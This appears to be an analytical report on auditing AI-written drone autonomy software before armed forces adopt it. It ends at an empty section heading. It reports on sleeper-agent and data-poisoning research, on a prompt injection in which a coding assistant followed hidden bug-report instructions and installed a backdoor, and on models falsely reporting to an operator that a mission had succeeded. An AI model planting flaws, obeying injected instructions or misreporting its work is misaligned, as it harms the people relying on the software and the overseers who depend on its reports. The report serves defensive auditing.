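# Auditing AI-written autonomy software before democratic armed forces adopt it

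## Autonomy software and the two ways AI enters it

Autonomy software lets an uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel navigate, plan, select or act without continuous human control. Much of the demand for it comes from the war in Ukraine, where both sides build millions of drones a year and human pilots still steer most of them. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) attributes the appeal of autonomy to electronic warfare, which can jam satellite navigation and cut the link between pilot and drone. A drone that finds its own way and makes some choices on board is much less vulnerable to both.

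Until recently, people wrote all such software by hand. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now write, change, test and review code, and a model used this way is called a coding model. Under an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, the US Department of Defense treats AI-generated code as unverified input and requires the same or similar review and security testing as for human-written code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A democratic state that buys a drone may therefore soon be buying code that no person wrote, for a machine that can carry explosives. The requirements it can sensibly set for that code depend on where in the machine the code sits and on what exactly the AI did.

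### The layers of a drone's software

The flight controller is the lowest layer. Many times a second, it reads the aircraft's sensors and sets the motors or control surfaces to hold the aircraft's height, attitude and course. It has no information about the purpose of the flight. The US Air Force separates this layer from the software above it in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* reports that Colonel Helfrich, an Air Force official, distinguishes flight autonomy, the tightly coupled, safety-critical software that keeps the aircraft flying, from the mission autonomy that directs it.

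A mistake in the flight layer can destroy the aircraft before it starts its mission. On 6 April 2026 one of these jets, a YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after take-off. Its maker, General Atomics, traced the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). The company's president told Aviation Week that the autopilot was a new design for the prototype.

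Mission autonomy software turns a goal into a route and a series of manoeuvres, including responses to obstacles and threats. On an armed aircraft, it may also determine which object to approach or attack. During one test of the YFQ-42A, an operator on the ground issued commands for more than four hours while mission software from Collins interpreted them and directed the aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. Separate software in the flight layer handled take-off and landing. This autonomy changes the operator's job. Briefing slides in the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* contrast direct control of an aircraft with "intent-based commands", and describe the new jets as "battle managed" in teams rather than flown.

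Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* explains that the Air Force keeps the two layers apart so that it can update mission software often without putting airworthiness at risk. Common software interfaces make this separation practical. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* describes a flight in which one aircraft switched from Shield AI's mission software to Anduril's in the air. The separation helps auditors because they need not recheck whether the aircraft can fly each time the mission layer changes. But the mission layer is harder to audit because it changes most often, and it also chooses where the aircraft goes.

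Orchestration software coordinates many drones at once. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, it merges intelligence feeds into one picture, assigns tasks, keeps aircraft out of each other's way and tracks whose drone is where. Ukraine's version, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas, and now connects a force with around 400 types of drone. CSIS expects such software eventually to select targets and the means of striking them, and argues that US rules on autonomous weapons should cover it.

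Calling a drone "autonomous" is therefore not very informative unless one also specifies the decision and the layer. *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost* (Yamada and Schaefer, 2025) gives the example of Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, an attack with over a hundred drones. People tasked and launched the drones, and software helped with navigation, timing and keeping the drones clear of one another.

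### When a weapon counts as autonomous

US policy classifies weapon systems by whether an operator selects the targets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

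Some weapons are easy to classify under the directive. Several Ukrainian drones have terminal guidance, which keeps the drone flying towards a target the pilot has already chosen if the link fails. These drones are semi-autonomous, however sophisticated their tracking, because a person chose the target. If a commander instead sends a drone to find and strike any tank of a certain model inside a ten-kilometre square, the weapon is autonomous. A person has chosen the kind of target and the area, but a type of tank does not count as a specific target group.

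The directive still classes a weapon system as autonomous if it is designed to let an operator step in and terminate an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. It calls this subclass operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems. Unarmed drones fall outside the directive, even when they fly entirely by themselves. Autonomy software is thus a much wider class than the software of autonomous weapons, and much of what follows concerns code that never selects a target.

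These are one country's definitions, and CSIS notes that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to them within 90 days. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* points out that there is no agreed international definition. Usage is inconsistent even within one text. CSIS writes in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

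### A model as component and a model as author

AI can enter any of the layers in two quite different ways, and most confusion about "AI in weapons" comes from running them together.

A trained model can run as a component of the system during flight. Training sets its behaviour by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights until its outputs fit a set of examples. The most common use on drones is computer vision. According to Transformer, some drones of the kind used in Ukraine carry a vision model on a cheap Raspberry Pi computer, which judges in a split second whether something is a target. Steckler finds that these models work reasonably well on the categories of equipment they were trained for, but the best detectors that fit on small on-board computers perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Opponents also try to deceive them. US Marines got past an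 AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, and both armies in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood decoys.

The difficulty with vision models is that nobody can list in advance the pictures they will get wrong. People often call such models non-deterministic, but with fixed weights they will normally give the same answer to the same picture twice. Retraining a model to fix its errors can also cause new ones. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" in self-driving cars, where training on crash data produced evasive manoeuvres so aggressive that they caused more crashes.

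A coding model can instead write ordinary software. A developer describes a function, the coding model returns source code, and a compiler turns that code into an executable program. The program runs aboard the aircraft without the coding model. Its source code is in an ordinary programming language and stays the same unless someone changes it.

Engineers can review AI-written code even though no one can reliably recover, by inspecting the coding model, why it wrote a given line. Whether a program does what it should depends on the program and a statement of what it should do, not on the author's reasons. If a line tells the drone to turn when it comes within 80 metres of a boundary, an engineer can read the line, run it at 79 and 81 metres, and in favourable cases prove mathematically that it behaves correctly at every distance. Mathematicians likewise check proofs without asking how the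 prover found them. Reasons would still help a reviewer, for example by explaining why the figure is 80 and not 60, and without them review is slower and some mistakes are harder to spot.

Software can be proved correct only in favourable cases. A proof needs a precise statement of the required behaviour and code of manageable size, and it rests on assumptions about the compiler, the processor and the sensors, any of which may be false. The vision model differs from the boundary check mainly in lacking a precise statement of what it should do. Engineers can print out all of its weights, but no one can define a tank in terms of pixel values, so there is no complete specification to prove the model correct against. Engineers can prove narrow properties of some networks, and beyond that they rely on testing and on limits imposed by other software.

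The distinction depends on the job a model does, so the same model can be a component in one case and an author in another. Anthropic's language model Claude is now a component of the Maven Smart System, a US targeting platform. Steckler cites a US intelligence official who credits computer vision with raising the number of targets processed from under 100 a day to 1,000, and the addition of Claude with a further rise to 5,000. If Claude wrote a map-drawing routine for the same platform, it would be the author of that routine, and reviewers could read the routine before anyone used it. A system in which a model writes new code during a mission and runs it at once is harder to classify. The product is ordinary code, but nobody can read it beforehand, so for review the model should count as a component.

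Many systems combine trained models and written code. Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness* reports that test pilots at Eglin Air Force Base have flown XQ-58 drones with software agents "ranging from scripted heuristics to deep reinforcement learning", that is, from hand-written rules to behaviour that a model learned by trial and error. In an earlier experiment, a trained agent flew one of these aircraft inside a multi-layer safety framework, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*. In the X-62A programme, which set machine-learning agents to dogfight against a crewed F-16, the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights, Edwards Air Force Base reports. A coding model could in principle write much of this kind of code,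 but the agent that does the dogfighting would still be a trained model, with the uncertainty that brings.

### A boundary-and-abort module

The example used throughout is a small piece of software that keeps a drone inside an approved area and brings it back when an operator sends an abort order or position data becomes unreliable. It sits between the mission autonomy software and the flight controller, and can override the mission autonomy software. The US Department of Defense has a similar requirement for weapons with autonomous functions. They must complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions or, if they cannot, break off or seek further input from an operator.

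The module has four inputs:

- the approved area, an outline on a map with an upper and a lower height limit, which the crew loads before take-off;
- the estimated position, with the time of the reading and an error bound *e*, the distance within which the true position should lie;
- the drone's speed and heading;
- any abort order that arrives over the radio link.

It outputs one of three commands to the flight controller (continue, turn inward or return), a status message to the operator and a log entry.

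Let *d* be the distance from the estimated position to the nearest edge of the area. Let *s* be the furthest the drone could travel towards that edge, counted from the moment of the reading, before a turn takes effect. The module may issue "continue" only while

*d* > *e* + *s*.

For example, a drone might fly at 15 metres per second with a position reading up to two seconds old, need 30 metres to complete a turn, and have an error bound *e* of 20 metres. Then *s* is 30 + 30 = 60 metres, and the drone has to turn inward once it is 80 metres from the edge. If the reading is more than two seconds old, or *e* exceeds 50 metres, the position counts as unreliable and the command is "return". The drone must then navigate by inertial sensors, which track its motion from the last good position but drift. Somebody has to choose between this and landing on the spot, which would avoid the drift but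 might put the drone on a road or in enemy hands.

Somebody also has to decide what the drone does when it loses contact with its operator. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises US forces to presume that most future operations will take place with poor connectivity or none, in which case an abort order may never arrive. A drone that came home whenever its link dropped would be useless under jamming, so this module flies on, even though jamming can also prevent the operator from stopping it.

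Three terms help explain how anyone could come to trust such a module. A specification is a precise statement of what the software must and must not do. For this module, it contains the inequality, the limits on age and error, and the rule that an abort order overrides everything else.

Verification means showing that the software meets its specification. A team might run the module through thousands of simulated flights, or try to prove that no combination of inputs produces "continue" when *d* is too small.

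Validation means showing that the specification and the system serve their intended purpose in real conditions. It requires test flights in wind and under jamming, and people who know what the commander wanted and can judge whether the drone did it.

The module could go wrong in at least three ways. One is that the code might depart from the specification. Suppose it restarts the two-second clock whenever the satellite receiver sends any message, including one that reports no position. If the receiver loses its signal but keeps sending messages, the clock keeps restarting, and the drone flies on while the module treats the last reported position as current. The faulty line looks harmless, but verification should catch it.

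The specification might also be wrong. Suppose it tells the drone to fly straight back to its launch point on an abort order, but the approved area bends around a town. The straight route back then leaves the area and crosses the town. Code that does this meets its specification, so it will pass verification against that specification. Only validation, or a reader who compares the specification with the map, will find the fault.

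Finally, the inputs might be false. An enemy can spoof satellite navigation by transmitting counterfeit signals, so that the receiver reports a position that is recent and has a small error bound but is several kilometres off. The inequality holds and the module issues "continue" while the drone is well outside its area. The Department of Defense's definition of system failure includes both spoofing and coding errors. Reading the module's code more closely would not help, because the code is correct. The drone needs a second source of position, such as the inertial sensors, and a rule for what to do when the two disagree.

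## What happens when a model writes the code

A human programmer could have written the line that restarts the clock, or accepted a specification that sends the drone across a town. Using a coding model instead changes how often such faults occur, what kind they are, and what a buyer can find out about the code's author.

### The model and the anonymous programmer

Nobody can inspect a coding model, or a human programmer's brain, and reliably find out why it chose 80 metres. A ministry that buys a drone rarely even learns which of the contractor's employees wrote the boundary module. If such opacity alone ruled out an author, no state could buy software. The employee differs from the model because someone can question, vet and punish her.

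Questioning a model about its code helps less than it seems to. A programmer asked to explain the 80 metres may remember a test flight, find an old email or admit that she guessed. A coding model will also answer, usually fluently, but in a new session it has no memory of writing the line, and the process that produces the explanation may differ from the one that produced the code. The explanation is still useful as a suggestion that a reviewer can check against the program.

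A state can look into a programmer's identity, debts and foreign contacts. The nearest equivalent for a model would be to examine its training data and the people who trained it, which a buyer can seldom do. But a buyer can test a model in a way that no employee would tolerate. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, had each of 32 models write the same 119 functions 100 times. This kind of test measures a model's error rate, a figure that hardly any contractor could supply for a programmer on its staff. The rate holds only for that version of the model and for work that resembles the test.

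Liability need not change much when a model writes the code. The programmer's employer, rather than the programmer, almost always pays for a defect under the contract, and the same contract can make the employer responsible for code written by any tool. Deterrence is weaker, however. A programmer who sabotages military software risks prison, but a model can't be imprisoned, and whoever tampered with its training may be abroad and unknown.

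A popular model can also introduce the same flawed coding patterns into competing contractors' products at the same time, whereas a programmer's bad habits affect only the code she writes.

Defence software can already contain code by people nobody can question, vet or punish, such as a pseudonymous volunteer who contributed to an open-source library years ago. A buyer who accepts that code has to rely on inspecting and testing it. AI-written code is closer to this than to code written by a contractor's employee. Code that an employee accepts from a model without reading is harder to classify. The file carries her name, but she can explain the code no better than anyone else, so a buyer needs to know which parts a model wrote, and which model, even where a person has signed for them.

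### A control station written by models

In 2025 Peter Burke, an engineer at the University of California, Irvine, had models write a drone's command-and-control station. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (Burke, 2025) reports that no human wrote any of its code. The station showed the drone on a map and let a pilot tell it to take off, fly to a point or come home. It ran on a small computer aboard the drone and served its controls as a web page, so the pilot needed only a browser.

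The station sat above the flight controller, ArduPilot, a human-written open-source program of about a million lines. Burke thought that writing a new flight controller or a full autonomy system was beyond the models of summer 2025, and did not attempt either. The models wrote the operator's end of the system but not the layer that keeps the aircraft in the air.

Burke began with Anthropic's Claude in a browser, asking for a program that would make the drone take off and hover, then for a web page with a button, then for a map. After a few requests Claude offered, unprompted, to add a return-to-home function and "geofencing boundaries", which is roughly what the boundary-and-abort module does. The conversation reached its maximum length before the station was fit to fly. Using Google's Gemini 2.5, which could take in about five times as much text, Burke got the station through a first test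 flight, although the drone's position on the map did not update properly. He finished the job in Cursor and Windsurf, code editors that let a model work across all the files of a project, and switched between Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini when one of them kept failing. He ended up with about 10,000 lines of code after about 100 hours, many of which he spent waiting for the models to respond.

The models were worst at keeping track of the whole project. Gemini lost the early parts of a conversation after about 500,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A seemingly small change, letting the pilot type in the drone's network address, proved surprisingly hard, and Burke believes the model could not track how an edit in one file affected the others. The flow of data between the drone, server and web page caused repeated problems, especially when the drone disconnected. When Burke asked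 for the code in smaller files, the models introduced new bugs. The stale-clock fault in the boundary module is similar, since it depends on what another component sends when that component loses its signal.

Burke ran the program, pasted any error message into the model and asked for a repair. He did not read the code line by line. This method finds faults that produce an error when the program runs, so his statement that version 2.0 had no known bugs is weak evidence against faults that would appear only in unusual conditions.

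The drone weighed less than 250 grams and flew over a field without people, with a geofence set and a manual radio control on standby. The pilot used the web page to arm it, launch it, send it to a point on the map and recall it. On earlier flights, the map once failed to update and the drone once did not respond to a take-off command. On the last flights, the pilot did not use the backup control. The link worked up to 100 metres, the furthest distance Burke tried.

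Burke compared the AI-written station with Cloudstation, a similar control station that he and several groups of students had written by hand over four years. He estimated that Cloudstation took about 2,000 hours, roughly 20 times as much labour as the AI-written version. That ratio is rough because he derived the students' hours from course credits, the students were learning as they went, and by 2025 he knew from experience what such a station needed. Cloudstation also had user log-ins and a database meant for swarms. The established control programs, QGroundControl and Mission Planner, are far larger, at 0.9 million and 1.7 million lines of code, and have many more features. The comparison covers only effort, since Burke did not count the defects in either system. He describes testing AI-generated code as an open problem that his work did not solve.

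He got better code from detailed requests than from loose ones, which is a reason to write the specification first in a procurement. He also found no standard way to save his prompt history, and some companies deleted it after a time, so a contractor that has not planned to keep such records may be unable to produce them.

### A later system with more checking

Burke's group then built a more ambitious system and checked it much more thoroughly. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes DroneServer, which lets a language model fly a drone by calling any of 98 functions. Models play both of the roles distinguished earlier. One model is a component of the system and gives the orders during the flight. Coding models, most recently Claude Fable 5, helped write the server that checks those orders and can refuse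 them. The project grew out of an existing open-source server with ten functions, so AI did not write everything it was built from.

Two sets of automatic tests check the code. The 937 unit tests each check a small piece in isolation and run at every change. Another 116 tests run the server against a simulated aircraft every night and whenever the main version changes. The released version passes all of these tests. The authors also reviewed the generated code, and one of them reviewed the safety-critical logic again before any real aircraft flew. A separate automated review, by language models that had not written the code, found further defects.

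Ramos Silva and Burke are careful not to overstate the independence of their automated review, which ran under their supervision and in the same environment as the work it examined. Nobody outside the two-person team reviewed the code, attacked it or repeated the tests. The simulated-aircraft tests exercised 61 of the 98 functions, and three functions have no specific evidence of any kind.

Software can express a drone's height above sea level, above its launch point or as a distance downwards. The code confused these at five points in the project's history, so that an order to fly 20 metres above the launch point became an order to fly underground. In one of the five cases, the launch point had moved because the autopilot resets it to wherever the aircraft was last armed. The released version passes all 1,053 tests but still has known defects. For example, it can report that it has armed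 the aircraft when it has not, and if it loses the data stream that shows whether the drone is airborne, it never requests that stream again.

The server also sent a "mission complete" message when the drone had finished only one leg of a journey, and the models commanding the drone treated the message as correct. In half of the failed trials, the model reported to the operator that the mission had succeeded. These models were flying the drone rather than writing its code, but a buyer has the same reason to check a coding model's report that its work is finished.

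The geofencing results are more encouraging. In 110 simulated trials, a user asked for a flight 50 kilometres away, and the aircraft never left its permitted area. In the main simulated campaigns, the server refused all 62 out-of-bounds commands from models. On real quadcopters in netted cages, 25 of 27 scored flights succeeded. AI-assisted code can therefore enforce a geofence against out-of-bounds commands, at least in tests that its own developers designed.

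Neither of Burke's systems was a weapon or went through military certification. Both come from a university laboratory with small drones and a safety pilot standing by. They provide no direct evidence about code that has to work under jamming or against an opponent who has studied it.

### How often the code is wrong

Larger samples give a better idea of how often models write faulty code. The most recent comes from a study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, published in October 2026. Each task gives a model the opening of a function and a comment saying what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. One set of tests then checks whether the program works, and another attacks it with input designed to exploit a particular weakness. The instructions never mention security. In total, 32 models from seven developers wrote 380,800 programs in five programming languages.

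Let *W* be the share of programs that work and *S* the share that both work and withstand the attack. The gap between them,

*W* − *S*,

is the share that a buyer would accept after ordinary testing and that an attacker could exploit. For the newest flagship models it runs from 13 per cent (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28 per cent (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro). Gemini's programs worked 94 per cent of the time, so about 66 per cent were both working and secure, and about three in ten of the working programs were not secure.

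The gap shrinks if the model gets 50 attempts at each task, because at least one is usually sound. But this helps only a buyer whose security tests can identify a sound one.

In every model family, the latest flagship writes more secure working code than the first one tested, which counts against earlier claims that models improve in function but not in security. But some weaknesses have come back. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest rate of integer overflow (a number too large for the space reserved for it) among the newest models, while its predecessor had almost none. OpenAI's newest models are worse than its 2024 models at avoiding reads beyond the end of a block of memory. A contractor that upgrades its coding model midway through a project therefore cannot assume that the old test results still hold. The same goes for a contractor that uses a smaller model to save money, because the smaller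 model was less secure in eight of the nine cases where the two sizes differed significantly.

Some of these weaknesses matter for drones. Almost every model wrote code that failed to clean text before writing it to a log, which lets an attacker forge entries. Investigators would want to rely on the boundary module's log after an accident. Programs in C, a common language for on-board software, were the most vulnerable for 27 of the 32 models. The models' code also often failed to check digital signatures properly. A drone might need such a check to confirm that an abort order is genuine. On that task, 71 per cent of working C programs were insecure, compared with 4 per cent of working Python programs, largely because a Python library requires the programmer to name the signature method. A well-designed library can therefore prevent a fault that models otherwise introduce most of the time.

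These rates come from tasks that each contain a known trap, and models had to answer in one attempt, without running their code. Ordinary code has fewer traps, and a careful contractor would let the model test and revise. But revising may not solve the problem. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a research review, describes SusVibes, a benchmark in which coding agents that could run and correct their own work changed real software projects. Most of their working solutions were insecure, even when the request hinted at the vulnerability.

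Other published rates vary widely. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports vulnerabilities in 55.8 per cent of 3,500 outputs from seven mostly older models. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 AI-attributed files on the code-sharing site GitHub, which found detectable weaknesses in 12.1 per cent of the files, with the highest rates in Python. The choice of tasks and detectors probably explains much of this spread. A buyer can therefore learn very little from the defect rate a contractor quotes for its coding model unless the contractor also describes the tasks.

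None of these percentages shows whether people do better. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, took 787,562 functions that people had written for open-source projects and had three models write each one again from its description. They then ran the same security scanner over both versions. The shares of functions with at least one security finding were:

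| Language | Human-written | AI-written (lowest to highest model) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 5.7% to 8.0% |
| Java | 3.0% | 6.1% to 19.6% |
| C | 8.9% | 6.7% to 9.4% |

In C the models look about as good as people, and they had fewer severe memory errors. But their C functions were less than half as long, averaging 11 lines against 26. Per thousand lines, the AI-written code had roughly 14 findings and the human code 8. Improta and colleagues think the models left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. In the boundary module, the rules for an old position reading or a wide error bound are code of this kind. A version without them would be shorter and easier to read, and it would be correct on every flight with good satellite reception.

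The scanner matches suspicious patterns, so it can flag code that is not vulnerable and it misses some real vulnerabilities. Most of the code generators were also old. Improta and colleagues tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks and found defects in about two thirds and possible vulnerabilities in about one third. They chose tasks that tend to cause trouble, so those shares do not describe the model's everyday work.

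As of mid-2026, leading models from Google and OpenAI still wrote working but exploitable code often enough that passing functional tests does not justify accepting it. The October study includes no Anthropic models, and Improta's small test provides only weak evidence about them. More importantly, none of these studies measured flight software. Their security tests mainly check for flaws an attacker could exploit, and would probably miss a stale clock or a confusion over altitude. Burke's two systems provide the closest evidence on such faults, but only as examples that don't show how common the faults are.

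### Errors and planted flaws

The faults described so far are honest errors. A planted flaw can look identical, but somebody arranged it, for instance by tampering with the model's training or with the code afterwards. The line that restarts the clock might be a mistake, or someone might have planted it so that drones would keep flying when their receivers lost the signal.

A reviewer who finds that line should remove it whether it is an honest error or a planted flaw. If it is an honest error, the team corrects it and looks for similar ones, but a planted flaw makes everything from the same source suspect. Random sampling gives a fair estimate of how often honest errors occur. However, whoever plants a flaw can choose the circumstances in which it appears, so thousands of clean samples may provide no evidence about how the code behaves in those circumstances.

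Attackers can tamper with a model by poisoning its training data, much of which comes from public web pages that anyone can write. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger phrase that made models produce gibberish. The number stayed about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A developer therefore cannot rely on the volume of its data to dilute the poison. The paper leaves open whether the result extends to much larger models or to more complex behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code.

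Hubinger and colleagues (2024) studied the complex behaviour directly in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code in one situation and exploitable code in another, then applied the standard methods for making models safe. The behaviour survived, and was most persistent in the largest models. Because the experimenters controlled the training, this is evidence that such a flaw would be hard to remove, but it doesn't show that an outsider could easily insert one. Neither experiment used a current commercial coding model or shows that any such model has been poisoned.

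A third result fits neither category neatly. The US security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote worse code when a request mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Its programs had vulnerabilities 19 per cent of the time without such a mention, and 27 per cent of the time when the request said that the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to do this, and suggested that it was a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line. If so, the extra flaws are honest errors in that nobody intended them, but they affect some customers more than others.

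This is one company's test of one model from early 2025, and it does not establish that newer models behave the same way. DeepSeek's later models narrowed the security gap in the October 2026 study, but the requests there had no political content, so the study cannot show whether those models still have this bias. A defence ministry could check for it by requesting the same functions with and without the name of its country or armed forces and comparing the results. Detecting a difference as large as the one CrowdStrike found, with a four-in-five chance of success, takes about 400 programs of each kind. A reviewer reading a single module could not notice it. Using a domestic model would lessen the worry about a foreign government's influence on training, but that model's developer may well have trained it on the same public web.

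## Auditability and records of origin

If a ministry learns that someone has poisoned a coding model, it will want to know which of its drones carry code the model wrote. It cannot find this out by reading the code, so it needs records, kept from the start, of which model wrote which code.

Software is auditable when an outsider can use records and artefacts to establish what it is, how its makers produced it and what they checked. An outsider here is anyone who did not write the software and does not want to rely on the word of those who did.

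Auditability is easily confused with transparency, explainability, traceability and verification. Transparency means disclosure. A contractor that hands over all its source code is transparent, but unless someone can show that the program on the drone was built from that code, the ministry can audit only the code and not the program. Explainability concerns the reasons for the software's behaviour, such as why the module turns at 80 metres and not 60. A coding model cannot reliably supply those reasons, and an audit can do without them. Traceability, which is one part of auditability, means that someone can follow each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests of that code. Verification shows that the software meets its specification, and an audit can establish whether anyone verified it, by what method and on which version.

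Suppose the boundary module with the stale clock comes with complete records of the model, the prompts, the reviewers and several thousand tests, all of which passed. None of the tests simulates a receiver that has lost its signal but keeps sending messages, so the fault went undetected even though the module is fully auditable. The records still help, because an auditor who reads the list of tests can notice that this one is missing.

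Suppose engineers find a boundary module on an old server and nobody knows who or what wrote it. They prove mathematically that it meets its specification. Anyone can recheck the proof, but no one can establish how the module was made, so it is verified but only partly auditable. Whether a ministry should fly it depends on how much the specification covers. A proof that the module never issues "continue" too close to the edge does not rule out a hidden function that broadcasts the drone's position. If the specification excluded such functions too, the module of unknown origin would be a better choice than the well-documented faulty one.

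Records of origin are no substitute for checking the code. They are useful because specifications are seldom complete, and because a ministry will sometimes discover a problem with a source years after accepting the code.

### An evidence package for the boundary module

An evidence package is the set of records, test results, analyses and approvals that a contractor delivers with the software. For the boundary-and-abort module, it should begin with numbered requirements, each linked to code and tests. The rule that a position reading more than two seconds old triggers "return" would link to the function that measures the reading's age, and to tests at 1.9 and 2.1 seconds. An auditor can then check when the function starts counting. Each line of code should also link back to a requirement, so that auditors can find lines that no requirement calls for. Such lines may be harmless, but somebody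 may have planted them.

The software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the module's components. These might include a geometry library that measures the distance to the edge, a library that checks the signature on abort orders, and the dependencies of both. When someone publishes a flaw in the signature library, the ministry can search its SBOMs to find which drones carry that library. However, an SBOM does not show who or what wrote the components.

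The package should name the coding model and its version, since a newer version can reintroduce a weakness that was absent from the previous version. It should also name the version of the tool the developer used to access the model. *Your Defense Code Is Already AI-Generated. Now What?* (Sandelin, 2026) describes how an attacker slipped an instruction into the official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, in July 2025. The instruction told the AI to wipe users' systems. The compromised version was publicly available for two days, and only a syntax error in the attacker's text prevented damage. A record of the model alone would not have identified the affected users.

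Prompts are the requests the developer typed, and the context is everything else the model read, such as the specification, neighbouring files, web pages and standing instructions. If the model worked from an old draft of the specification with a five-second limit, the saved context would explain the faulty line better than any explanation the model generated afterwards. The context can also contain an attack. Sandelin cites a demonstration by the security company Trail of Bits in which a coding assistant read a bug report containing instructions invisible to the developer, followed them and installed a backdoor. A contractor that kept only the typed request would have no record of the attack. Burke found that tools do not always save even the typed requests, so the contractor has to arrange storage before work starts.

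The package should record which version of the code each reviewer read, how much of it they read, and what instructions they were given. In a controlled study that Sandelin cites, thirty professional developers reviewed a web application with seven known vulnerabilities. On average they found a third of them, and one developer in five found none. Telling reviewers to concentrate on security improved detection by a factor of eight. A signed approval is weak evidence unless the record also shows what the reviewer was looking for. The US Department of War's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a playbook for its software teams, advises them to monitor the ratio of human review to AI output, and warns that approval becomes "compliance theater" when reviewers can't keep up.

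Test results should come with the tests, the simulator settings and records of earlier failures. A coding model may have written the tests as well as the code, and the playbook lists references to non-existent functions as one sign of poor AI-written tests.

### From source code to the program on the drone

Reviewers read source code, but the drone runs a compiled program, called a binary. Unless someone can link the two, the audit package may describe a different program from the one in the aircraft. A signed build record provides this link using a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. The hash changes if anyone alters a single character in the file.

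1. The build platform fetches one exact revision of the source code, which it identifies by its hash.
2. It compiles the code in a fresh environment and computes the hash of the resulting binary.
3. It writes a record of the platform, the process, the inputs and the binary's hash.
4. It signs the record with a private key.
5. The ministry computes the hash of the binary it received, checks the signature and the match, and confirms that its reviewers approved that same revision of the source.

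SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry specification that grades records of origin. At the first level, a record exists, but anyone could forge it. At the second, a hosted platform produces and signs the record, which exposes tampering after the build. At the third, the platform also protects the build itself by isolating each run from the others and keeping the signing key out of reach of the steps that the software's developers control. The attack on the US software company SolarWinds shows why the build needs protection. The attackers compromised the company's build platform and added malicious behaviour during each build, so a review of the source code would not have found it.

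None of the levels measures code quality or protects against a producer that deliberately makes malicious software. Code with the stale clock would still pass through a third-level build and receive a valid signature.

A ministry that does not want to trust the contractor's build platform can ask for a reproducible build. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party can recreate a bit-for-bit identical copy from the same source code, build environment and instructions. The ministry compiles the module on its own machine and compares hashes. If they match, the contractor's binary came from that source code. The contractor has to supply the exact compiler version and settings because, as Reproducible Builds' *What's in a build environment?* explains, compilers change their output as they improve. Differences in timestamps or file order can also prevent a match.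 The two builds also have to be independent, because if the ministry uses a corrupted compiler supplied by the contractor, both sides will produce the same corrupted binary.

### Why rerunning the prompt is not enough

An auditor usually cannot check AI-written code by rerunning the prompt and comparing the results, as they could by recompiling source code. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token and then normally picks one partly at random, and one different token near the start of a function can change everything after it. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely token. But *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that hardware effects, such as the way graphics processors run many calculations at once, can still change the output, and that GPT-5 does not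 let users set the temperature.

Code generated again from the same prompt sometimes differs only trivially. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) ran one prompt 50 times on Claude Haiku 4.5 and got six distinct files, with differences in things like variable names, spacing and comments. In other cases, according to *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), the programs have different structures. Either way, the files' hashes will not match. The model's developer may also have withdrawn the version that wrote the code.

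The contractor should therefore save the model's output, with its hash, when it is generated. Generation doesn't need to be reproducible, as compilation does, but it does need a faithful record. Rerunning a saved prompt can still help an investigator. If the stale clock turns up in 30 of 100 reruns, the model is probably prone to that mistake, although a poisoned model would also repeat it whenever the prompt contained the trigger. If it never turns up, the investigator has more reason to ask who edited the file afterwards.

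Standard build records do not trace code back to the model that generated it. SLSA defines source as something that people directly wrote or reviewed, and traces origin no further. In version 1.2, SLSA (2025) added a track for the writing, review and management of source code but kept the definition. A module that a model wrote and nobody read does not fit it. A provenance record made when the model generates the code supplies the missing information about its origin.

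### What the US instruction requires

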